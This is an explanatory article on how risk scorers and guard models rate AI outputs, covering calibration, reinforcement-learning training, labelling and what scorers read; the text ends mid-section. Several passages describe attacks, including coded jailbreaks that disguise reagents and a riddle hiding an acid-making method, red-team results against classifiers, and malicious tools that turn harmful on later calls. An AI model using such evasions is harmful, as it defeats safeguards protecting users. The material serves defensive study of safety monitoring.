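# Scoring the risk of AI outputs with models trained by reinforcement learning

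## What risk scores are and how reinforcement learning trains a scorer

A risk scorer is a model that reads the output of a generative AI model and returns a number estimating how likely the output is to violate a safety policy, or how serious the violation is. The safety policy is a written set of rules, such as rules against giving instructions for making weapons or encouraging self-harm. The generative model, or generator, may write text, make pictures or act through software tools. Many scorers are themselves language models, and one that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe is called a guard model. Developers first trained guard models by supervised learning on labelled examples. Since 2025, several have turned to reinforcement learning, in which the scorer generates its own answers and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely.

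Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain, and the answer recommends adding bleach to an acid cleaner, which gives off chlorine gas. The scorer receives the question, the answer and the safety policy, and returns a risk score of 0.83. If the operator filters out every answer at or above a threshold of 0.7, the user never sees this one. The operator may later audit stored conversations by running a newer scorer over them to find harmful answers that the filter let through. Before releasing a new generator, its developer may also give it thousands of test prompts and count how many answers score above the threshold.

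Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work of all three kinds. Specially prompted or fine-tuned Claude models look for particular violations in real time, summaries of past traffic bring out misuse that shows only across many conversations, and before a release models grade Claude's test responses while humans check the grading. An audit can matter most when the filter has failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company went back to the raw transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. (That audit covered what people had typed, so strictly speaking it scored prompts and not outputs.)

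### Probability, severity and priority

The 0.83 in the example could be a probability, meaning that about 83 of every 100 outputs with that score violate the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, defines its task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. This probability doesn't measure how bad the violation is. For example, a swear word in a children's app may be an almost certain but trivial violation.

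Other scorers measure severity. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 with five bands, from benign to extreme. A strict platform flags everything from 20 upwards, and a loose one only from 60. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-step scale, from negligible consequences to death, permanent disability or complete financial ruin. For agents that use software tools, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action the agent took. The top grade goes to chains of actions that escalate, such as sending content to an outside address and then deleting the record of it. This kind of grading can reveal problems that a yes-or-no measure misses. For example, one defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope.

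A score may also set the order in which cases are reviewed. Reviewers can read only a small part of the traffic, and what they should read first depends on probability and severity, and perhaps on how many people will see the output. The simplest rule multiplies probability by severity, so a 5% chance of a harm rated 100 comes before a 90% chance of a harm rated 4. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a system for biology and self-harm that uses something close to a priority score. Small, fast classifiers pick out content, which a slower reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, then reviews. A high score from a small classifier means that the content deserves a closer look, and most of it may be harmless.

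Researchers use terms that blur these meanings. Ding and colleagues call their severity score "calibrated", by which they mean that they rescaled a judge model's scores so that outputs labelled safe fall between 0 and 40 and those labelled unsafe between 40 and 100. A score of 80 is therefore not a probability of 80%. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists "controversial" as a severity level between safe and unsafe, but defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement. The team found such cases by training a stricter and a looser model and marking the items that the two classified differently. This procedure finds disputed outputs, which can be mild or severe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, use "risk score" to mean how much a training example erodes a model's safety, so their score does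 not rate outputs.

Using the probability that an output is unsafe as a severity score makes classification measurably less consistent across levels of strictness. Ding and colleagues took this probability from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and chose a separate threshold for each of three levels of strictness. They measured performance with F1, which is high only when a scorer both catches harmful outputs and avoids flagging harmless ones. On responses, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 81 at the moderate level and 69 at the strict one, while the F1 of FlexGuard's severity score ranged only from 76 to 83. FlexGuard's consistency is partly due to the benchmark, which grades severity by the same kind of rubric that shaped FlexGuard's training labels.

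### The basic measures, on a million outputs

Suppose a generator produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The scorer flags 900 of those, along with 1% of the 999,000 harmless outputs, or 9,990 false alarms. The last two rows of the table depend on the scores themselves, so assume the scorer is crude and gives every flagged output 0.9 and every other output 0.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
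|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all outputs that are harmful | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall | share of harmful outputs that the scorer flags | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless outputs that the scorer flags | 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged outputs that are harmful | 900 / 10,890 ≈ 8% |
| False omission rate | share of allowed outputs that are harmful | 100 / 989,110 ≈ 0.01% |
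| Ranking quality (AUROC) | chance that a random harmful output scores above a random harmless one, ties counting half | 0.945 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, over groups of similar scores | 0.009 |

If harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, a scorer that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 1% of harmless ones will be wrong in about eleven of every twelve flags. Harmless outputs are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision, the share of flags that are correct, to 47%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a scorer that flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time and this one is right only 99.0% of the time.

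This problem tends not to show up on test sets, because their makers balance them. If half the items were harmful, the same scorer would have a precision of 99%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would be 0.94, compared with 0.15 on the million outputs. Comparisons of guard models mostly report F1, and an F1 from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to how many false alarms a deployed filter will raise.

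AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halve every score and it stays the same, while the probabilities become wrong. Calibration is the property that halving destroys, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To compute ECE, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) sets out, one sorts N cases into groups B₁ to B_M by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps by group size:

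ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |Acc(Bₘ) − Conf(Bₘ)|

In the example, the scorer gives the flagged outputs a 0.9 probability of harm, but only 8% are harmful, a gap of 0.82. Because these outputs make up about 1% of the traffic, they add less than 0.01 to the ECE. A scorer can therefore have an excellent ECE even when nearly all its alarms are false. Conversely, a scorer that gives every output 0.001 is perfectly calibrated in this example but has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

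### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing language model on inputs paired with the answers it should give. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the right answer to each input. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of their 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. They taught the model to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first token serves as the score.

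Reinforcement learning does without the written answer. The developer gives the scorer an input, samples an answer from it (usually some reasoning and then a verdict) and computes a reward, in the simplest case 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Training then raises the probability of the rewarded answers. The basic rule for doing so, REINFORCE, follows this gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[(R − b) ∇ log p_θ(y | x)]

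Here J is the expected reward, x the input, y the sampled answer, p_θ(y | x) the probability that a scorer with weights θ gives to that answer, and R the reward. The baseline b is roughly the reward one would expect on that input. Answers that do better than the baseline become more likely and the others less so. Say the output is harmful and the scorer, sampled eight times, returns "unsafe" six times. With the average reward of 0.75 as the baseline, each right answer enters the update with weight 0.25 and each wrong one with weight −0.75. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of the scorers discussed below, gets its baseline from a group of answers in this way. (The "policy" in its name is the model under training, not the safety policy.)

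Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the scorer's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen copy of that model. It discourages the scorer from abandoning coherent reasoning for some odd pattern of words that happens to earn reward. It also slows learning, and with a very large β the scorer hardly learns at all. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes the penalty in its objective, whereas Liu and colleagues set β to zero and report that their moderation models improved as a result.

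When a scorer outputs only a verdict, supervised training and reinforcement learning push it in the same direction on each item, on average, but with different strength. Let p be the probability that the scorer gives the verdict that matches the item's label. Supervised training follows the gradient of log p. REINFORCE with a reward of 0 or 1 follows, on average, the gradient of p, which equals the gradient of log p multiplied by p. If p is 0.01, the push towards the labelled verdict is therefore a hundred times weaker under reinforcement learning. This slows learning on hard items but also reduces the effect of wrong labels.

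Supervised training and reinforcement learning need different data when the scorer reasons before it answers. Supervised training needs examples of reasoning to imitate, which *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) takes from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Reinforcement learning needs only the label, because it strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct verdict. It does not by itself train the scorer to report its actual probability estimate. That requires a reward based on a proper scoring rule, which is highest on average when the scorer reports that estimate.

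All of this training changes the scorer's weights. A developer can instead leave the scorer fixed and use its score as a reward in training the generator, which then learns to produce outputs that score as safe. Developers can do either without the other. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard by supervised fine-tuning on more than 1.19 million samples and then used it as a feedback signal for a generator. Zheng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the scorer, which they used to guard generators that they left unchanged.

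### From cost models to scorers trained by reinforcement learning

In the early work, reinforcement learning was used to train the generator, not the scorer. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark answers as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm and to rank pairs of answers by harmlessness. They used supervised training on these judgments to build a "cost model" that gives the more harmful answer in a pair a higher cost, with harmful answers scoring above zero and harmless ones below. They then trained the generator to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) later objected that this method gives no formal guarantee that the finished model respects the limit.

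Llama Guard, released two months after Safe RLHF, made the scorer a separate product and included the list of forbidden categories in its input so that users could change the list. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) enlarged the training set to 86,759 items, many of them disguised attacks, and added a label for refusal, since a harmless response may be either a useful answer or a needless refusal. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues prompted a language model with narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains an apology or judgmental language, instead of training a grader for the purpose. They added a weighted sum of the resulting probabilities to the generator's reward, and needed only 518 hand-labelled responses to tune the prompts.

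The change came in January 2025, when *GuardReasoner* (2025) presented a guard model that gives its reasoning along with its verdict. In May, *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) trained one for images and text by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct format and correct verdicts. RSafe followed in June, without the supervised stage. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had first trained its Safety Reasoner with rewards for matching human experts' judgments, and that it was using the model to block unsafe images and videos during generation. The Meta study and FlexGuard followed within four months.

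It is hard to tell from the papers' headline results how much reinforcement learning contributed. On the BeaverTails benchmark of harmful responses, Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 with reinforcement learning and 0.72 without it. But their comparison model had received only instructions and no training, so the gap doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of training in general. FlexGuard provides a clearer comparison. Supervised training on safe/unsafe labels gave an average F1 of 64.6 on responses, supervised training on graded severity labels gave 77.7, and a further stage of reinforcement learning gave 80.3. Of the total gain of about 16 points, about 13 came from the better labels and about 3 from reinforcement learning.

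The case for reinforcement learning is strongest where labels are scarce. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched supervised training on tens of thousands, and that adding a reinforcement learning stage helped less as the supervised data grew. Their data came from Meta's platforms and was not limited to AI outputs. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its open reasoning models. *MedGuardBench* (2026) compared methods on medication safety and found that GRPO had the highest recall for unsafe cases, while another method with the same supervised starting point gave the most accurate verdicts. Supervised scorers have also become very small. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on WildGuard's data with extra labels from GPT-4.1.

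## Writing the safety policy and collecting labels

Reinforcement learning rewards a scorer for matching its labels, so training also reinforces the labels' mistakes. Suppose a share η of the labels in some group of similar outputs is wrong. If a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0, the correct verdict earns 1 − η on average and the wrong one earns η. When annotators mislabel a random 10% of items, the correct verdict still earns 0.9 on average and the wrong one 0.1, so the errors mainly slow learning. Mistakes concentrated in one kind of output are more dangerous. Suppose the policy forbids "medical advice" and its writer meant to allow answers that repeat the dose printed on a packet, but most annotators mark those answers as harmful. For these answers η is above one half, and further training makes the scorer more confident in the wrong verdict.

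### What the label describes

For a chatbot, the obvious unit to label is one response, read together with its prompt. NVIDIA's guard model *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* labels the prompt and the response separately. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user asks how to shoplift and the assistant declines, so the prompt is harmful and the response is not. If the exchange had only one label, some annotators would mark it harmful, and a scorer trained on their labels might learn to penalise refusals.

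An agent may cause harm through a sequence of actions, so *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) labels the whole record of requests, tool calls and results. It doesn't count a malicious request alone against the agent, since the agent may have refused it. A failed tool call breaks a rule against attempting an operation but not a rule against completing it, so the policy writer has to choose between the two wordings.

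Yes-or-no labels are the quickest to collect, but graded ones keep more information. An operator can merge grades later, but can't recover them from yes-or-no labels. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) has grades ranging from legitimate messages through cold promotion and aggressive repetition to phishing, and only the top grade triggers escalation. Graded labels produced most of FlexGuard's improvement. However, annotators who agree that a message is spam may still disagree about its grade.

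If the policy has several categories, annotators can record either whether an output breaks any rule or every rule it breaks. Feng and colleagues use the full list so that the reward can distinguish a complete answer from one that catches one violation and misses three. The full list is much harder for both annotators and scorers to get right.

Borderline cases need their own instructions. OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", to say which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to provide a way to send cases to human review. Its sample spam policy lowers the severity by one grade when a case is unclear. Some developers discard unclear cases, which keeps the labels clean, but then the scorer gets no training on them and a test set becomes easier than real traffic.

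### One answer under two policies

Suppose a bank uses one of NVIDIA's sample policies, which forbids investment advice and stock recommendations. A user with £5,000 in a savings account paying 1% asks its chatbot whether to move the money. The chatbot replies that many people "in your position" would choose an index fund, which has tended to earn more over ten years or longer. Two careful annotators could disagree about this reply, because it doesn't tell the user to buy anything but "in your position" comes close. The bank can settle this by adding to the policy that advice includes any suggestion to buy, sell or hold, even one phrased as what other people do. Annotators would then label the reply a "violation".

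The same reply is safe under the policy of a financial education app. That policy allows general information about types of investment but forbids naming a particular security or telling users how much to invest.

A developer can put the same reply in the training set twice, once with a policy that allows it and once with a policy that prohibits it. A scorer that ignores the policy will return the same verdict both times and get one wrong, so it has to use the policy text to get the full reward.

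### Fixed taxonomies and policies read at run time

Many guard models learn one fixed list of categories. As OpenAI points out, a traditional classifier infers the rules from labelled examples rather than from the policy itself, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. If a scorer takes the policy as part of its input, the operator can change the rules by editing the policy text.

Scorers with fixed categories do badly on rules outside those categories. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested several on whether an agent's actions complied with a supplied policy. Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.60, almost exactly what a model would get by flagging everything. Llama Guard 2 had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 near zero, so it must have flagged almost nothing.

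OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model in two sizes, receives the policy in its system message and the content to classify in the user message. It writes its reasoning and then an answer in the form the policy specifies, such as a 0 or 1, a rule number or a short rationale. OpenAI describes the model as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, which was trained by reinforcement learning, but has not published how it trained the open version.

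CoPE also receives a policy and a text, but returns a single token, 0 or 1, with no reasoning. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on triplets of policy, text and label, without reinforcement learning. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, then four more ranging from permissive to strict. For some subjects they also made small variants, such as a hate speech policy with one protected group removed. The same text can therefore have opposite labels under different policies, like the chatbot's reply about index funds.

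In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label matched. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was further trained from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The extra training raised F1 by less than 3 points on two public moderation sets.

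Models did worse on an outside test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. Models must name the exact set of rules violated. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules, the next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest level rewrites everything in invented terminology.

| Exact matches | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
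|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The model's performance collapses at the middle level mostly because it has to combine the rules. It does far better when given each rule separately with the relevant exceptions. The exceptions and conditions alone add about 1,200 tokens to the input, while OpenAI recommends 400 to 600 for a whole policy. An operator with a long policy can therefore gain a lot by splitting it up, though this requires more calls.

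CoPE's advantage over guard models with fixed categories depends on how unusual the policy is. On texts and policy versions held out from training, Chakrabarti and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech, compared with 0.74 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.80 for ShieldGemma, which both use fixed categories. On Ethos, an outside hate speech benchmark, CoPE scored 0.84, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.83 and ShieldGemma scored 0.82. The fixed categories already cover hate speech as most people define it, so reading the policy adds little on that benchmark.

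Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, has since tested a larger successor on policies absent from its training data. According to *CoPE-B-A4B*, the successor averaged an F1 of 0.81, 5 points above its starting model. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.75, 3 points above its starting model. Zentropi wrote the policies for both training and testing, which favours its scorer, but the result suggests a scorer can learn to follow a written policy from supervised training alone.

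A scorer that accepts a policy as input may not use it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took outputs that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to take custom policies, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. An operator can run both checks on its own policy in an afternoon, and they may be more informative than a published ranking, which can change with the benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard beats the DynaGuard of the same size by 22 points on the benchmark from AdaGuard's developers but loses by 2 points on the one from DynaGuard's developers.

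OpenAI says that well-trained dedicated classifiers can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes a lot of time and computing power to run. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total compute. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that differ from those in the supplied policy, so reviewers should check a cited rule against the policy before relying on it.

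### Where labels come from

Labels from people cost far more than labels from models. If three annotators each label 10,000 items at one minute per item, they need 500 hours in total. A model labeling the same items would read 20 million tokens if each item and its policy come to 2,000 tokens. At the prices in Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), that costs about $50 with GPT-5.4 and 60 cents with gpt-oss-120b, although reasoning would add to both. The choice between people and models depends mainly on what kinds of mistakes the developer can tolerate.

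Trained annotators do best with rules that leave little to judgement. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite overload and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of reviewers as reasons, and they accept a policy for training only if independent readers' labels would match with an F1 of at least 0.9. Their model, CoPE, scored lowest on harassment, with an F1 of 0.73, and they could not tell whether the cause was inconsistent data or the subject itself. Domain experts can judge things that other annotators can't, such as whether laboratory instructions would work. They are scarce, so it makes sense to reserve them for hard cases and for checking other people's labels.

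Models can agree closely with experts. Zhang and colleagues had three models vote on each label in SafePyramid, and domain experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the resulting labels. Agreement figures are hard to interpret without the violation rate, because two annotators who each flag 5% of items at random will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. In SafePyramid's simplest policies, about a third of the rules are violated, which would put chance agreement near 55%, so 90% is a good result there.

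Models typically make systematic mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined errors on their benchmark and found that models matched keywords regardless of who was speaking or whether the statement was negated. For example, a model might treat a chatbot's quotation of a prohibited view as an endorsement. Models also applied exceptions based on a single phrase. A model that labels a whole training set will repeat such mistakes throughout it, and reinforcement learning amplifies these clustered errors.

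Chakrabarti and colleagues combine models and people in a method they call binocular labelling. They write a policy, have a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and label the same texts under both versions with an automated tool. People review only the texts whose two labels differ, then clarify the policy and repeat until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9. This finds ambiguous wording with little human review, but if the tool makes the same mistake under both versions, the labels match and no one reviews the text.

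Developers can also generate examples from the written rules. Feng and colleagues change either a permission in the policy or what the agent did, and keep the other fixed. This yields many pairs of cases on either side of a boundary, which are rare in real traffic. Synthetic data can also contain unrealistically many violations. The average SafePyramid conversation breaks five or six rules, whereas most real outputs break none.

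Supervised training on reasoning adds another way for label errors to spread. NVIDIA used a larger model to write explanations for existing labels, and Li and colleagues gave their teacher model the correct verdict before it wrote its reasoning. If the label is wrong, the teacher will write a plausible argument for the wrong verdict, and the scorer will learn to imitate it. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these explanations, but it still rewards the scorer for reaching the wrong verdict.

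### Label noise and data splits

Errors in test labels limit the accuracy that anyone can measure. If a share η of yes-or-no labels is wrong, independently of the scorer's own errors, a scorer with true accuracy a will show a measured accuracy of

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect scorer will have a measured accuracy of 90%. Label errors also narrow the gap between scorers, so true accuracies of 95% and 90% are measured as 86% and 82%. A scorer with a measured accuracy well above 90% has probably learned the annotators' mistakes, which can easily happen if the same model labels both the training and the test data.

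The effect is much larger when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are harmful and annotators are wrong about 1% of items. They would label 990 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones as harmful. A perfect scorer would flag only 990 of these 10,980 outputs, a measured recall of 9%. Having a second annotator check every output labelled harmful, about 1% of the total, would remove most of these errors. Small error rates also matter when the label is a list of violated rules. If a policy has 33 rules, the average for SafePyramid's hardest policies, and each rule's label is 99% reliable, a perfect scorer would match the full list only about 72% of the time.

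A disagreement between the scorer and a label may also mean that the policy is badly worded. Zentropi's *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026) describes separate tools for correcting the labels and the policy. The policy tool generates many rewordings, tests each against the labelled examples and keeps the best. This can improve a vague policy, but it also fits the policy to any errors in those examples.

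Test data must not contain near-copies of training data, or the test will partly measure memorization. A random split doesn't prevent this. If a data set pairs each text with 20 versions of a policy, and the developer puts a random tenth of the rows in the test set, almost every text in the test set will also appear in training. The developer should instead group rows that share an origin, such as the same text, conversation or attack template, and assign each whole group to either training or testing. Feng and colleagues keep related variants together this way. Searching for exact duplicates will miss paraphrases, so it helps to find the closest training example to each test item and read the most similar pairs.

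Policies need to be split between training and testing, just as texts do. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image scorers, has one test set for the families of policies used in training and another for definitions that were not used in training. Examples that a developer used to reword the policy also count as training data, so the final test needs labels that were not used in the rewording.

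## Choosing what the scorer reads and how it produces a number

If annotators read a whole conversation and the scorer reads only the last reply, its scores will differ from their judgments on some outputs no matter how much it is trained. The developer therefore has to decide what the scorer reads before deciding how to train it. Extra input can reveal more kinds of harm, but it takes more compute to process and adds irrelevant text that can affect the score.

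### The response, with or without its prompt

Reading only the response takes the least compute. With a prompt of 1,500 tokens and a response of 500, adding the prompt quadruples the amount of text. The response is often enough, since working instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever the question was, but the scorer also needs the prompt when the prompt sets up a code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had Claude refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". In one example, the user poses a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", and the poetic answer is a method for making hydrochloric acid.

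Anthropic's older defence used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that reads the response together with its prompt, and had red-teamers attack both systems. They counted an attack as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The red-teamers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. This is about half the rate per query, though the new system needed 50% more computation.

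These counts are weak evidence. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious attacks, so finding two could easily be luck. The new classifier was also a larger model than the earlier one that read responses, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. The coded answers are a better argument for including the prompt, because some are impossible to decode without it.

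A scorer that reads the prompt may judge the prompt instead of the response. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points and WildGuard's by 31. The rates for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for scoring prompts and responses, changed by less than one point. An operator can run the same test with its generator's refusals, which a scorer with this fault may flag in large numbers.

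### Whole conversations and tool calls

Some harm only becomes visible over several turns. A user might ask how a login page works, then what its error messages reveal, then for a script that tries many passwords. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, generated conversations that escalate like this to test classifiers for cyberattack requests. They scored only the users' messages, not Gemini's replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the classifier, missed 8.6% of short attacks and 13.5% of multi-turn ones. It also flagged 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Such conversations are harder to classify, but measuring how much the earlier turns help would require also running the classifier on the last turn alone.

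The amount of computation depends on how often the scorer rereads the conversation. A conversation of 20 turns with 500 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens, but a scorer that rereads it from the beginning after every turn processes 105,000. Storing the computation for earlier turns avoids most of this repetition.

An agent's tool calls can do damage that its written replies never mention, and whether a call is dangerous may depend on what the tool returned earlier. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious tools that behave normally during trial calls and do harm only when a later call has a particular combination of settings. For example, one search tool turns harmful when the call exports results with cross-checking switched off. The agent makes three trial calls, and the scorer then accepts or rejects the final call. Yan and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B,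 on different parts of the record of these calls.

| What the scorer read | Malicious calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Final call only | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Trial calls and results only | 12.8% | 41.1% |
| Both, as raw text | 9.2% | 20.7% |
| Both, condensed into fixed fields | 4.6% | 18.8% |

The history mainly helps the scorer accept harmless calls, nearly all of which it rejects when it sees only the final call. The condensed version counts things like warnings and mismatched identifiers, so the scorer doesn't have to find them in a long log. Without training on the task, GPT-5.4 flagged 78% of the malicious calls and 80% of the harmless ones, so it could not tell them apart. The trained scorers may therefore have learned patterns specific to the benchmark. On tools from two other benchmarks, Yan and colleagues' scorer still accepted only 2.4% of malicious calls,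 but it rejected about a quarter of harmless ones. The three trial calls also delay the agent, which has to make them before it can do anything useful with an unfamiliar tool.

### The generator's activations

A scorer can also read the generator's activations, the internal values the generator computes as it processes each token. To answer a coded request, the generator has to decode it, so its activations may represent a meaning that the text conceals. Obtaining them also takes almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple classifier on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

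On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, an activation classifier on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped almost as many attacks as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 that read the text. Averaging the two scores stopped more than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights of this average on the test set, which slightly inflates its measured performance, though equal weights did nearly as well. The activation and text classifiers' scores also agreed less than the scores of two text classifiers did, so the activation classifier probably detects something that text classifiers miss. On its own, the activation classifier flagged more harmless science questions.

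The main drawback of an activation classifier is that it works for only one generator and requires access to that generator's internals. Audits can instead ask the generator to assess its own conversation, which doesn't require such access. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tried a signal that transfers between generators, the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step. After ten tokens of a response, its scorer predicts how likely the full response is to be unsafe. Each training target is the share of 16 continuations, sampled from the same point, that a judge model called unsafe.

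On one generator, Qwen3-8B, the scorer's average squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.016 for a version that saw only the chosen tokens and 0.115 for the best existing guard model. Almost all of the improvement over the guard model therefore came from training on the right target rather than from the richer input.

### The probability of "unsafe"

Most guard models get their score from the probability of a label token. If z_v is the model's raw score for token v after reading input x, the probability of "unsafe" is

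p(unsafe | x) = exp(z_unsafe) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, Controversial, for disputed cases. In strict mode it counts these as unsafe and in loose mode as safe. An operator can do the same with probabilities. If an output gets 0.30 for safe, 0.45 for controversial and 0.25 for unsafe, its strict score is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 and its loose score is 0.25.

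The two modes make comparisons with other guard models tricky. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, but this average uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An operator has to pick one mode in advance, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older model, PolyGuard. On responses, strict mode alone averages 83.6, ahead of the best competitor, WildGuard, at 79.9.

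Label probabilities become less informative when the scorer reasons first. Once the scorer has written that an output breaks a rule, "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, so its probability mostly reflects that conclusion. Sampling the reasoning several times and taking the fraction of samples that end in "unsafe" gives a better estimate. If six of eight samples end in "unsafe", the score is 0.75. This takes eight times as much compute as sampling once.

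### Comparing the likelihoods of two labels

Yan and colleagues use labels that may take more than one token, "high_risk" and "low_risk". Their scorer computes the log-probability of each complete label given the input, s_high and s_low, and turns the pair into one number:

r = exp(s_high) / (exp(s_low) + exp(s_high))

If s_high is −1.2 and s_low is −2.0, the labels have probabilities of 0.301 and 0.135, and r = 0.301 / 0.436 = 0.69. Because r depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities, −11.2 and −12.0 would also give 0.69. But both labels would then have extremely low probabilities, which usually means that something is wrong with the prompt or the input format. Logging the sum of the two probabilities along with r helps catch this problem.

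The scorer can reject a call by only a narrow margin. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, a document-editing tool behaved normally on the first trial call and returned inconsistent checksums on the next two. The agent then proposed exporting a shared document with change tracking off, though the call also contained reassuring settings such as a safe mode. The scorer rejected the call with r = 0.562, which means it gave "high_risk" only 1.28 times the probability of "low_risk". A threshold of 0.6 would have let the call through. Yan and colleagues chose the threshold on the training data instead of setting it by hand, and they penalized accepted malicious calls more heavily than rejected harmless ones.

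### Cost models and activation classifiers

A cost model replaces the label with a single number computed from the model's last hidden state h:

C = w · h + b

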